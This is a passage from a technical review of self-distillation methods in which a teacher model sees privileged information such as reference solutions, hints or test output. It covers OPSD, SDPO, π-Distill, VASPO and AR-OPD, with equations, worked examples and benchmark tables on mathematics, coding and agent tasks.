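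In the mathematics experiments, forward KL did better than reverse KL. On the 2025 AIME, which has 30 problems, a student with 1.7 billion parameters scored 36.7% before training. With forward KL, it scored 43.9% after 50 training steps and 41.1% after 100. With reverse KL, it scored 37.5% and 35.0%.

Stylistic words, such as connectives between reasoning steps, often had larger divergences than mathematical tokens and could have dominated training, so Zhao and colleagues capped the contribution of each vocabulary item at each position. In the example above, "so" contributes 0.290. A cap below that would stop "so" from affecting the update, and the small remaining term would slightly raise "wait". The cap can therefore preserve some of the hesitation that the loss would otherwise remove.

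### The same solutions, copied or consulted

Zhao and colleagues compared OPSD with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples several attempts at a problem and rewards each by comparing it with the group's average. The scores are average percentages over three mathematics competitions.

| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
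|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 61.2 | 61.8 |
| Fine-tuning on solutions | 35.8 | 58.6 | 59.8 |
| GRPO, best checkpoint | 37.7 | 62.7 | 64.0 |
| OPSD, step 100 | 42.5 | 61.4 | 63.4 |
| OPSD, best checkpoint | 43.4 | 63.6 | 64.8 |

All three models got worse when they copied the solutions and better when a teacher consulted solutions from the same dataset, as expected if imitating someone else's text causes the harm. OPSD's lead over GRPO is less certain. At the two larger sizes, it depends on choosing OPSD's best checkpoint, and at step 100 OPSD is slightly behind.

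OPSD generated far less text than GRPO, with one attempt of 1,024 tokens per problem against GRPO's eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens. But Robert and Qader cite a measurement at equal budgets in which an OPSD step took longer, at 20.6 seconds against 11.2 for GRPO.

Zhao and colleagues used Qwen3 models that can either reason at length before answering or answer directly. Besides giving the teacher the solution, they turned long reasoning on for the teacher and off for the student. The student could therefore have gained from the teacher's way of reasoning as well as from the solution.

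### Using test output as feedback

Many programming tasks have no worked solution, but running the code produces plenty of information. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses that information in a method called SDPO. The student writes several programs for a problem, and the environment runs them. If one succeeds, the teacher gets it as a sample solution when scoring the others. If none does, the teacher gets the error output, which might report a division by zero on line 73 and the input that caused it. The student wrote every sample solution itself, so SDPO's teacher has much less information than one given a developer's patch.

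In a simple example, a user asks for a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the student writes `range(1, n + 1)`. The feedback is "Don't include n." With this in its context, the model's probabilities change mainly at the few tokens that set the end of the range. GRPO can't locate the fault like this because it gives every token in an attempt the same credit. If $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ and $\bar{r}$ the group's average, the two methods assign

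$$A^{\text{GRPO}}=r_i-\bar{r},\qquad A^{\text{SDPO}}(v)=\ln\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)},$$

where $v$ is any possible next token. In the earlier example, SDPO would give "wait" $-1.79$ and "so" $+0.31$. If every attempt fails, GRPO's credits are all zero, while SDPO can still learn from the error messages.

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 contest problems from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench v6. A model with 8 billion parameters solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated attempts.

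In another experiment, the informed teacher generated its own programs with the feedback in view, and the student trained on the successful ones by supervised fine-tuning. That student reached 42.7%, about six points below SDPO, even though this approach required twice as many generations. Few experiments compare an informed teacher's writing with its scoring so directly, and in this one scoring the student's own output worked clearly better.

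But these results measure how well the model does on problems it trained on. Hübotter and colleagues held back half of each problem's tests for the evaluation, but trained on all the problems. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, repeated the experiment with separate problems for training and testing. After 200 steps, SDPO had raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 18.4 points on held-back tests for the training problems. On new problems, SDPO lowered the model's score by 2.5 points, while GRPO raised it by 3.7. Two other models showed the same pattern, losing 0.5 and 9.9 points on new problems with SDPO and gaining 4.9 and 2.6 with GRPO. The comparison between writing and scoring has the same limitation, because it used the original set of problems for both training and testing.

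SDPO also compares ways to set up the teacher. An exact copy of the current student did poorly because the two drift together. Its best score was 36.1%, and training eventually broke down. A teacher frozen at the start reached 48.8%, and two kinds of teacher that slowly followed the student reached 49.3% and 50.6%.

Showing the teacher more did not always help. By step 60, students had reached 39.9% with error output alone, 42.6% with sample solutions alone and 48.3% with both. Adding the student's failed attempt to the teacher's prompt lowered this to 44.5%. A teacher that had seen the failed attempt generated answers with the same test output as the student's 30% of the time, compared with 10% without it. SDPO also needs a model that can use feedback. Its advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and it did worse with one older model of 1.5 billion parameters.

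### An informed teacher that writes like the student

When a task is so hard that the student never gets near a solution, the teacher can only score attempts that went wrong early. π-Distill, the method in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, therefore has the informed teacher write the trajectories, but trains it to stay close to what the student might have written.

It was designed for learning from commercial models that hide their reasoning and show only their actions. The researchers collected successful attempts by DeepSeek V3.1, a much larger model, and turned them into three kinds of privileged information:

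- the sequence of tool calls with their arguments, such as a request for the details of a named customer
- the names of the tools alone, which leaves the teacher to work out the arguments
- a hint in which the model being trained summarises the successful attempt

Teacher and student share one set of weights and differ only in whether this information, written $c$ below, is in the prompt. The teacher's objective is

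$$J_T=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,c)}\big[R(\tau)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,c)\,\|\,\pi_S(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

$R(\tau)$ is the reward for trajectory $\tau$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for doing things that the student would find unlikely. The student's objective uses the same trajectories:

$$J_S=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,c)}\left[\frac{\pi_S(\tau\mid x)}{\pi_T(\tau\mid x,c)}\,R(\tau)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,c)\,\|\,\pi_S(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

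Training holds the student's probabilities fixed when optimising $J_T$ and the teacher's fixed when optimising $J_S$. The fraction in $J_S$ is the weight that Guide uses to correct for a hint. The full objective is $\alpha J_T+(1-\alpha)J_S$, so $\alpha=1$ trains only the teacher, $\alpha=0$ only the student, and $\alpha=0.5$ both equally.

The penalty favours a teacher that works towards the answer instead of jumping straight to it. For a fixed student, the teacher that maximises $J_T$ has probabilities proportional to $\pi_S(\tau\mid x)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta}$. In the four-file bug example, suppose the student searches first 80% of the time, guesses the right file 5% of the time and guesses wrongly 15% of the time. If a fix earns 1, a failure earns 0 and $\beta=0.25$, the ideal teacher searches first about 94% of the time, even though it has been given the information to edit the right file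 immediately. Searching earns the same reward as a direct edit, and the student is much more likely to do it.

This is nearly the same mixture that outcome filtering would produce. But a real teacher starts from the model's existing behavior when given the privileged information, and limited training may leave it far from the ideal. With $\alpha=0$, it isn't directly trained to hold back.

### Results on customer service and travel planning

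The paper tested π-Distill on τ-Bench, where an agent handles customer requests by calling tools, and on TravelPlanner, where it plans trips under constraints. It modified both benchmarks, for example by using a cheaper model to simulate τ-Bench's customer, so the scores aren't comparable with published ones. Training on τ-Bench used only the retail tasks, so the airline tasks test performance in a new domain. The table gives percentage scores for Qwen3-8B, averaged over three runs.

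| Training | TravelPlanner | τ-Bench retail | τ-Bench airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.5 | 23.9 | 6.7 |
| Fine-tuning on actions, then reinforcement learning | 31.3 | 23.5 | 6.0 |
| Fine-tuning on actions and reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 32.3 | 29.1 | 8.0 |
| Scoring by an informed copy, plus reward | 37.5 | 27.3 | 14.0 |
| π-Distill, student objective only | 40.7 | 31.1 | 12.0 |
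| π-Distill, both objectives | 41.1 | 30.6 | 7.3 |
| π-Distill, teacher objective only | 44.1 | 29.7 | 9.3 |

On the first two tests, every version of π-Distill beat the usual recipe of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, even when that recipe could use DeepSeek's reasoning. The airline results are too noisy to rank the methods, because there were only 50 tasks and repeated runs of the same method often differed by several points. Training only the teacher worked surprisingly well, given that the student was never trained directly. The two share weights, and what the teacher learned with the information in its prompt evidently carried over to the student, whose prompt lacks it.

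The row for scoring by an informed copy is the paper's own "OPSD", which is not quite the method of Zhao and colleagues. Its objective adds the task reward:

$$J=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_S(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(\tau)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_S(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,c)\big).$$

With the original loss, a student can match the teacher perfectly without solving anything. This method also rewards the student for success, which partly protects it against unhelpful feedback from the teacher.

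On TravelPlanner and the retail tasks, the teacher that wrote attempts for the student to imitate did better than the teacher that only scored, the reverse of what Hübotter and colleagues found on LiveCodeBench. This is probably because π-Distill trains its teacher to write attempts the student can imitate, whereas the LiveCodeBench student copied an informed model's successes. The very low starting score on the retail tasks may also have mattered, because the student's own attempts contained little that a scorer could use. So the rule that the teacher should write nothing looks too strict, at least for tasks like these.

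The results also depended on how far the information moved the teacher away from the student. π-Distill's scores generally fell as the initial divergence between the two grew, which fits the realizability gap in Choudhury and Sodhi's bound. The scoring method usually did best with the fullest information, tool calls with arguments. But on the retail tasks with Qwen3-8B, that information produced the largest divergence and the worst result. Training the teacher alone had the opposite problem when the teacher saw only tool names. It soon became almost identical to the student and learned to ignore the names.

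### Scoring the turns of a coding agent

A coding agent's attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so it matters where in the attempt the teacher gets its information. *OPRD* (Luo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) uses two kinds of reminder for failed attempts. A global reminder, based on the output of the final tests, stays in the teacher's context throughout. A local reminder follows a tool output that the agent ignored or misread, and the teacher sees it only while scoring the agent's next turn. The student trains toward the teacher's probabilities with reverse KL. When an attempt passes, the student trains on its own text.

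The method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on three SWE-bench benchmarks by 11.3 points. That gain comes from the whole procedure, including the initial supervised fine-tuning on 8,000 successful coding trajectories and 2,000 examples of following reminders. On 200 validation tasks, errors such as ignoring a tool's message or editing code without evidence fell from 446 to 222. Luo and colleagues discard any reminder that reveals the reference patch, so they don't rely on the scoring alone to prevent leaks.

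The content of the feedback also affects which decision the student learns to change. In an example from *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026), an agent chooses the wrong tool and passes it a placeholder argument. A teacher that sees only the resulting error mainly penalizes the placeholder, while one given a short diagnosis based on the rest of the attempt mainly penalizes the choice of tool.

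### Composer 2.5

Cursor also used scoring by an informed copy to train the commercial coding model in its editor, starting from the open model Kimi K2.5 (*Introducing Composer 2.5*, May 2026). When a turn could have gone better, Cursor writes a short hint and inserts it at that point in the context. The model with the hint is the teacher, and the model without it is the student. A KL loss moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's for that turn only, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues on the whole attempt.

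In Cursor's example, an agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets a "Tool not found" error and carries on. One error among hundreds of calls barely affects the final reward. The hint lists the available tools, so the teacher assigns less probability to the wrong call and more to a valid one. Cursor applied the method to behaviours ranging from coding style to how the model communicates.

The announcement doesn't specify the direction of the KL divergence, the weight of this loss or the number of turns it affected. It also doesn't include a comparison between Composer 2.5 and a version trained without the hints, so we can't credit the model's improvement to them. Nor does it specify whether any hints were based on reference patches or hidden tests.

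A later paper by researchers at Cursor and the University of California, Berkeley fills some of these gaps. Frans, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, state that Cursor used a version of their techniques for Composer 2.5, although their own experiments use Qwen3-Coder-30B. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)+\lambda\sum_{t\in\mathcal{F}}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid h_t,f_t)\big),$$

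where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of turns that fail some criterion, $f_t$ is the hint for turn $t$, $\lambda$ is the weight of the hints, and $\bar\theta$ marks a copy of the current weights that the update treats as fixed. Once the agent meets every criterion, $\mathcal{F}$ is empty and only the reinforcement learning remains. Before using a hint, they check that the model does better on average when it can see it.

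They tested the method on seven rules for how an agent should report its work. Before training, the agent never included a table in its reports, and rewarding tables through reinforcement learning didn't change this because there was no success to reinforce. With hints, 85% of reports included a table. The share that met a rule about the commands the agent had run rose from zero to 64%. The training didn't measurably affect the agent's coding, since it solved 33% of its tasks with or without it.

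These hints were fixed sentences, one for each rule, and contained nothing about the specific bug. A list of available tools is similar, since the agent can use the same list on its next task. The success of such hints shows that the scoring mechanism can teach an agent new habits. But because they avoid most of the risk of a reference patch, their success is weak evidence that a teacher could safely read the patch.

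## Does grading the student's own words keep the answer out?

A teacher that only scores the student's own words can still leak the answer, because its scores depend on the answer and change what the student is likely to write next time. How much of the answer leaks depends on which words the scores reward.

### What the scores measure

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information*, worked out what a token's score means when teacher and student share the same weights. Write $x$ for the task, $c$ for the privileged information and $y_{<t}$ for the text so far. The score is

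$$u_t=\ln\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,c,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}=\ln P(c\mid x,y_{\le t})-\ln P(c\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

The first expression is the log-ratio that SDPO uses as its credit, which is the pointwise mutual information between the token and $c$. The second follows from Bayes' rule, provided the model's probabilities with and without $c$ are consistent with each other. It measures how much the new token raises the probability of $c$, so a token scores well if it would help a reader guess the answer.

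A token scores lower when the student has good grounds for writing it. In the moto bug, suppose again that the helper function's name has a probability of 0.001 under the student and 0.90 under a teacher with the patch. Writing the name at that point scores $\ln 900\approx 6.8$. Once a search has displayed the name, the student might give it a probability of 0.85, and the score falls to 0.06.

The four-file bug shows how such scores can make the student worse over many tasks. Suppose the student searches first 80% of the time and edits each file 5% of the time, while a teacher with the patch searches 10% of the time and edits the right file 90% of the time. Searching scores $-2.1$ and a direct edit to the right file scores $+2.9$. Under forward KL, the best student matches the teacher's average over the four possible patches, so it searches 10% of the time and edits each file 22.5% of the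 time. Its chance of fixing the bug falls from 85% to 32.5%, so the imitation gap appears again even though the student wrote every attempt itself.

Reverse KL gives a very different result because it heavily penalises actions to which the teacher assigns almost no probability. A direct edit to any one file is such an action under three of the four patches. If the teacher gives each wrong file a probability of 0.0001, the best student searches about 96% of the time.

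But reverse KL does not protect expressions of doubt in this way. A teacher that has the solution gives "wait" a low probability, whatever that solution is, so the penalties on that word are consistent across tasks and don't cancel out.

Shen and colleagues found this pattern when they scored a 4-billion-parameter model's attempts at the 2025 AIME. The scores favoured words such as "Given" and "holds", which follow easily once the solution is known, and penalised "Wait", "Maybe" and "Alternatively". They then trained five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and all five did worse with these self-distillation scores added to GRPO than with GRPO alone. Qwen3-8B averaged 57.4% on five mathematics benchmarks with GRPO alone and 30.6% with the scores added.

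Their remedy reverses the sign, so training pushes the student away from the informed teacher. They cap the reward for words the teacher rates as less likely and switch the term off when the teacher becomes too certain. Qwen3-8B then reached 65.7%, and all five models beat GRPO by 2.1 to 11.5 points. Training collapsed within about 70 steps when they removed the teacher from the formula, so the gain depended on the solution. The obvious risk for software tasks is that reversal rewards anything that seeing the solution makes less likely, including an edit to the wrong file. It therefore relies on the task reward to separate useful doubt from error.

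Scores of this kind may also be a poor measure of whether an attempt is correct. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) cites a study in which the teacher's scores tracked the reference solution more closely than correctness. The loss per token was about the same for correct and incorrect attempts, and much of it came from punctuation and common function words.

### Less doubt, weaker reasoning

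The controls in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* give good evidence that the solution itself causes the damage. The researchers used different teachers to train a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 15,000 mathematics problems. The student was a thinking model, one that reasons at length before answering, and the larger teacher had 8 billion parameters. Scores are averages over three competitions, with 16 attempts at each problem.

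| Teacher | Score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.2 |
| Larger model, without the solution | 39.2 |
| Larger model, with the solution | 35.0 |
| Copy of the student, with the solution | 30.8 |

The same larger teacher improved the student when it worked without the solution, but made the student worse when it was given the solution. All five thinking models trained with an informed copy got worse, by 0.8 to 6.4 points. The 6.4-point drop, shown in the table, is the 17% relative loss mentioned earlier.

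The contrast between thinking models and models tuned only to follow instructions is weaker than it first appears. Two instruction-tuned models improved after training on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, but only from 55.3% to 55.9% and from 48.8% to 49.4%. Of the two thinking models trained on the same puzzle, one fell by about a point and the other gained 1.6 points.

Zhao and colleagues may have gotten better results with their OPSD because they switched off long reasoning for their student. In another control, a 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 59.1% to 53.2% when it trained on attempts written with long reasoning on. The score barely changed, at 59.0%, when long reasoning was off during training and on again for the test.

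The harm depended on how long the models could reason at test time. With limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as before or better, but at 32,000 tokens and above they only matched their starting scores or fell below them. When the teacher could see the solution, it wrote short answers and remained accurate. The student learned to write short answers too, but it didn't have the solution that let the teacher do so accurately.

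*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* does not claim that the loss of doubt caused the lower scores. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* They first had a 7-billion-parameter model solve 100 problems with and without a worked solution in its prompt. Adding the solution cut the average answer from about 13,000 tokens to about 1,900, and cut words of doubt such as "wait" or "maybe" from 182.5 per answer to 8.8.

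They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers, either all written unaided or all written with the solution in view. Its score on the 2024 AIME fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on the unaided answers, and from 54.8% to 20.2% after training on the others. Outcome filtering would have kept both sets, since all the answers were correct.

That experiment used an informed teacher's own writing. When the teacher saw the full solution but only scored the student's attempts, the student's performance on the 2024 AIME still fell by about 40%. The drop was smaller when the teacher saw the solution without its long reasoning, but the student still performed worse than before training.

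Kim and colleagues tested the effect of doubt separately by running GRPO with no informed teacher and penalising ten words of doubt wherever they appeared. Answers became shorter and scores fell, though less than under self-distillation. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar result. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, but only 30% after fine-tuning on 800 of its own reasoning traces with expressions of doubt suppressed. Losing the habit of doubting therefore explains part of the drop in scores under self-distillation. Other causes may contribute, since the penalty lowered scores less, but the ten words don't cover every way of expressing doubt.

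Kim and colleagues attribute self-distillation's frequent success in other fields to the tasks there being less varied. A chemistry dataset on which it worked well had 2,400 questions but only six main types of problem. When they trained a model on 128 mathematics problems or fewer, it quickly reached high training scores with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, the shorter answers began to hurt even the training score. Self-distillation did more harm on unfamiliar problems when the model had trained on fewer problems. Similarly, Adhinarta and colleagues found that SDPO raised scores on the programming contest problems used in training but lowered them on new ones. Bugs from different projects are more like a varied set of tasks, because each repository has its own conventions to discover.

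### Fewer kinds of solution

Self-distillation can also raise the average score while making a model's attempts more alike. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, studied a teacher that reads one of the student's own correct attempts, called a demonstration, while it scores the others. They derived the policy that this training would ideally produce:

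$$\pi^\star(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{1+\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[i(y;c\mid x)\big]\Big).$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $c$ is a demonstration, $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the student close to the starting model, and $i(y;c\mid x)$ is the pointwise mutual information between a whole attempt $y$ and the demonstration, given $x$. Ideal reinforcement learning would put the reward in the exponent instead, so the ratio between the probabilities of two equally correct attempts would stay the same as under $\pi_0$. Self-distillation shifts that ratio toward the attempt that looks more like the usual demonstration.

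Suppose a bug has two equally good fixes, and the model writes fix A three times as often as fix B, so three quarters of the demonstrations show A. If seeing a fix triples the teacher's odds of favouring it, and $\beta=0$, the ideal student writes A 84% of the time instead of 75%. If that student then writes the demonstrations and serves as the teacher in the next round, its share of A rises to about 92%.

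Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared the method with GRPO on multiple-choice science questions. The table gives, in percent, the average accuracy of a single attempt (pass@1) and the share of questions answered correctly in at least one of 16 attempts (pass@16).

| Model and training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, one demonstration | 72.7 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, three demonstrations | 73.4 | 78.5 |
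| Olmo-3-7B, GRPO | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B, one demonstration | 69.1 | 75.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B, three demonstrations | 68.7 | 75.3 |

With Qwen, GRPO scored 71.9 on pass@1 and 83.6 on pass@16, while self-distillation with three demonstrations scored 73.4 and 78.5. Robert and Qader describe these differences as a rise in pass@1 and a fall in pass@16 during training, but the figures compare two methods and don't show that either score changed from its starting value.

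Nicolicioiu and colleagues also designed a task that requires variety. The model has to find a path through a network in which some valid routes are shorter than others. The self-distilled model relied on the easy routes and almost completely failed when the test removed many of them. Giving the teacher varied demonstrations from other models didn't prevent this.

For a coding agent, the loss would matter mainly when the agent can make several attempts at a bug. It would also make the agent's attempts less useful as data for outcome filtering and steering, which both need varied attempts. The study doesn't cover teachers that read error messages. These teachers respond to what a particular attempt did and may narrow the range of the student's attempts less.

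### Citing a solution that isn't there

Scoring can also teach a student to refer openly to privileged information. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a model trained this way appeals to a "reference solution" while solving a problem, although its prompt contains none. The phrase was natural for the teacher, which had a solution in its context, and training made the student more likely to use it.

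Zhang measures how far a teacher asks for things the student would not say. The support gap is the total probability that the teacher gives to tokens that the student considers very unlikely at that point:

$$\text{gap}_\tau=\sum_{v} p_T(v)\cdot\mathbb{1}\big[p_S(v)<\tau\big].$$

Here $p_T(v)$ and $p_S(v)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and student assign to $v$ as the next token, and $\tau$ is a small threshold. If $\tau$ is 0.01, the moto helper's name alone contributes 0.90 to the gap before the agent has found the helper. On 1,000 mathematics problems, the gap grew with the length of the solution given to the teacher and was larger near the end of the student's attempt. By then, the student's reasoning may have moved away from the reference solution while the teacher's predictions still follow it.

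Zhang's remedy, AR-OPD (anchored residual on-policy distillation), uses two informed teachers. One reads the whole solution. The other reads only the first half, without the final answer, and serves as an anchor. The target for the student is

$$\log q_\lambda=\log q_{\text{part}}+\lambda\,\big(\log q_{\text{full}}-\log q_{\text{part}}\big)-C,$$

where $q_{\text{part}}$ and $q_{\text{full}}$ are the probabilities from the half-informed and the fully informed teacher, and $C$ makes the target's probabilities add up to 1. With $\lambda=0$ the student follows the half-informed teacher, and with $\lambda=1$ the fully informed one. Values in between add part of the difference, called the residual.

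Averaging log-probabilities instead of probabilities matters when the teachers strongly disagree. Suppose the half-informed teacher assigns the helper's name a probability of 0.001 and the fully informed one assigns it 0.90. With $\lambda=0.6$ and only one alternative token, the target is about 0.19, whereas an ordinary weighted average would give 0.54. The method weakens the push toward an unsupported name but doesn't remove it, since 0.19 is still far above the student's 0.001.

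Zhang trained a 7-billion-parameter model and counted shortcuts in 5,000 answers at each of 21 checkpoints. Fixed rules flagged answers that referred to unavailable solutions, used cues missing from the prompt or claimed certainty without a derivation. At the last checkpoint, AR-OPD had 18 flagged answers and the ordinary method had 23, so the reported 21.7% reduction is a difference of five answers out of 5,000. The averages over all checkpoints are better evidence and show a larger reduction of 42%, from 12.95 flagged answers with the ordinary method to 7.52 with AR-OPD. Both methods had more flagged answers at the last checkpoint than on average. Explicit references to a solution were rare with both methods, but rules like these can't detect a conclusion that is merely unsupported.

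AR-OPD averaged 70.3% on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, code, science and medicine, compared with 67.9% for full imitation of the informed teacher and 58.2% before training. The mathematics gains call for some caution because no single setting achieved both of the reported scores: the 74.6% on MATH500 matches the result for $\lambda=0.8$, and the 57.5% on AMC23 matches $\lambda=0.6$. AMC23 also has only 40 problems, and the lead over full imitation there is one problem.

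### Filtering the scores or changing what the teacher reads

Other remedies try to identify which part of the teacher's signal comes from the answer alone. According to Robert and Qader, Purified OPSD adds a teacher that is given the answer but not the problem. This teacher's preferences can't come from understanding the problem, so the method subtracts them from the signal. The student's expressions of uncertainty then remain stable. In the moto case, a model shown only the patch would also favour the helper's name, so subtraction should remove much of the push toward it.

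DemoPSD instead follows the teacher where its probabilities are close to the student's and ignores it where they are far apart. Robert and Qader report that DemoPSD did better than both GRPO and SDPO while preserving diversity. The rule would block the unexplained helper name, but it could also block corrections the student needs. A teacher may disagree strongly because the student has made a mistake that its visible evidence already exposes, such as misreading a test failure.

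A trainer can also change what the teacher reads. Robert and Qader describe an experiment in which Kara and Ersoy replaced the reference solution with a critique aligned to the student's steps. Another model copied the correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones, in the student's style. Students trained this way scored 5.27 points higher than those whose teacher read the reference solution, and 16.11 points higher than those trained with GRPO. The critique changed the teacher's probabilities mainly where the reasoning had gone wrong, while the reference solution changed them throughout the attempt, even at tokens that were already correct.

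The second comparison in Robert and Qader's review, by Yu and colleagues, used a stronger model as the teacher. On C-Eval, a set of Chinese-language exam questions, students scored 63.0% when the teacher had no privileged information and 59.5% when it had the final answer. Step-by-step hints that left out the working raised the score to 71.3%. Robert and Qader conclude that useful information conveys a skill without giving away the result.

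The evidence doesn't clearly rank every kind of information, though. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, a teacher given only the final answer did less harm than one given the full solution. That teacher was a copy of the student, and it may use an answer differently than a stronger model would. For a software task, the equivalent of a hint might be "compare how the neighbouring function reads its filters", which an agent can check for itself and reuse elsewhere.

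### Using the solution to predict success

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VASPO*, give the solution a different job. They train a value model that reads it alongside the student's unfinished attempt and predicts how likely the student is to finish correctly without help. The credit for each token is then

$$A_t=G-V(h_t,z),$$

where $G$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, $h_t$ is the problem with the text so far, $z$ is the solution, and $V$ is the prediction made before the student chooses its next token.

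This arrangement largely keeps the answer from favouring one token over another. Since $V$ doesn't depend on the next token $v$, its average effect on the update is zero:

$$\sum_v \pi(v\mid h_t)\,\nabla\ln\pi(v\mid h_t)\,V(h_t,z)=V(h_t,z)\,\nabla\sum_v\pi(v\mid h_t)=0.$$

The solution can make the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. In practice, this doesn't hold exactly, because Wu and colleagues update the value model on each batch of attempts before using it to score that batch.

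In the four-file example, the value model would predict 0.85 before the student's first choice. An attempt that searches and succeeds gets $1-0.85=0.15$. A direct edit gets 0.15 when it happens to be right and $-0.85$ when it is wrong, which averages $-0.60$ over the four possible patches. Training therefore favours searching, whereas the informed teacher's scores penalised it. This is close to Vapnik and Vashist's original idea, in which privileged information helps a learner judge its examples but doesn't supply the labels.

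VASPO does add back some of the teacher's preferences. Where a token already has positive credit, the teacher can multiply that credit by 0.8 to 1.2, which changes the size of the reward but can't turn it into a penalty. In the example, searching would get 0.12 and a lucky edit 0.18.

Wu and colleagues found that a 4-billion-parameter model trained with VASPO averaged 53.2% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.6% for PPO, the reinforcement learning method on which VASPO builds. Plain OPSD lowered the same model's score from 49.8% to 34.8%. On the four benchmarks used to test VASPO's parts separately, PPO scored 53.5%, adding the informed value model raised this to 55.7%, and adding the teacher's weights raised it to 56.3%. Most of the gain in mathematics therefore came from the value model's predictions of success. The gain on logic puzzles was smaller, and most of it came from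 the teacher's weights.

The full solution was also more useful here than the answer alone, which gave 54.6% on the four benchmarks. A value model can use the intermediate steps to judge an unfinished attempt, but its predictions improved only late in the attempt and were worse near the start. Wu and colleagues tested only tasks that the model answers in a single turn. They warn that in interactive tasks, the value model must not use feedback from the end of an attempt to judge its earlier steps.

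### From mathematics to coding agents

Most of this evidence comes from competition mathematics and from models with at most 8 billion parameters. Shen and colleagues and Zhang also ran code tests, but these involve writing short functions, with no repository to search and no tools. In Zhang's tests, imitating the fully informed teacher barely changed the scores, from 79.2% to 78.8% on HumanEval and from 77.5% to 78.5% on MBPP. AR-OPD reached 82.6% and 80.4%. On extended versions of the same tests, Shen and colleagues' reversed scores beat GRPO by 1.2 and 2.3 points, but Shen and colleagues don't report results for ordinary self-distillation there.

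Tools could make the problem worse. When a student writes all the text itself, the scores over a whole attempt add up to $\ln P(c\mid x,y)-\ln P(c\mid x)$, again assuming consistent probabilities. A student that reasons its way to the solution can therefore get the same total as one that leaps to it. With tools, much of the evidence comes from outputs that the student didn't write and gets no credit for. In the four-file bug, the search scores $-2.1$, the tool output then reveals the file, and the edit that follows scores close to zero because the student now gives it a high probability too. The direct edit still scores $+2.9$. Training on these scores would therefore favor leaping more strongly in an agent than in a model solving a mathematics problem, unless a task reward or the direction of the KL divergence offset the effect.

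The coding agents that Luo and colleagues trained with reminders don't show this effect, but none of the reminders given to their teacher revealed the reference patch. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* suggests that short hints, such as those Cursor used for Composer 2.5, may suit long agent tasks better than full solutions.

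## Does the gain come from the privileged information?

A method that uses the answer usually changes other things too. P2T compares several continuations at each stage, prefers short ones, runs extra models to check the work, and produces more training data than outcome filtering. In self-distillation, the teacher gets the solution, but it often also gets a different prompt and reasons in a different mode. Any of these changes alone could improve the student.

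### P2T against outcome filtering

*From Patches to Trajectories* trained two students, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, on data from each of its two teachers. Outcome filtering could use every executable SWE-Gym task, but P2T could use only the roughly 1,800 with a working reference patch. One version of P2T used every trajectory the method produced, and a size-matched version used a random sample as large as the outcome-filtered set. The table gives the percentage of issues each student resolved in a single attempt.

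| Student, teacher | Benchmark | Outcome filtering | P2T, size-matched | P2T, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, Qwen3-Coder-480B | Verified | 39.6 | 42.4 | 50.4 |
| 32B, Qwen3-Coder-480B | Lite | 28.7 | 29.3 | 36.0 |
| 32B, GLM-5 | Verified | 38.4 | 39.2 | 49.0 |
| 32B, GLM-5 | Lite | 31.6 | 33.6 | 38.6 |
| 14B, Qwen3-Coder-480B | Verified | 36.0 | 37.6 | 43.2 |
| 14B, Qwen3-Coder-480B | Lite | 22.0 | 23.3 | 30.0 |
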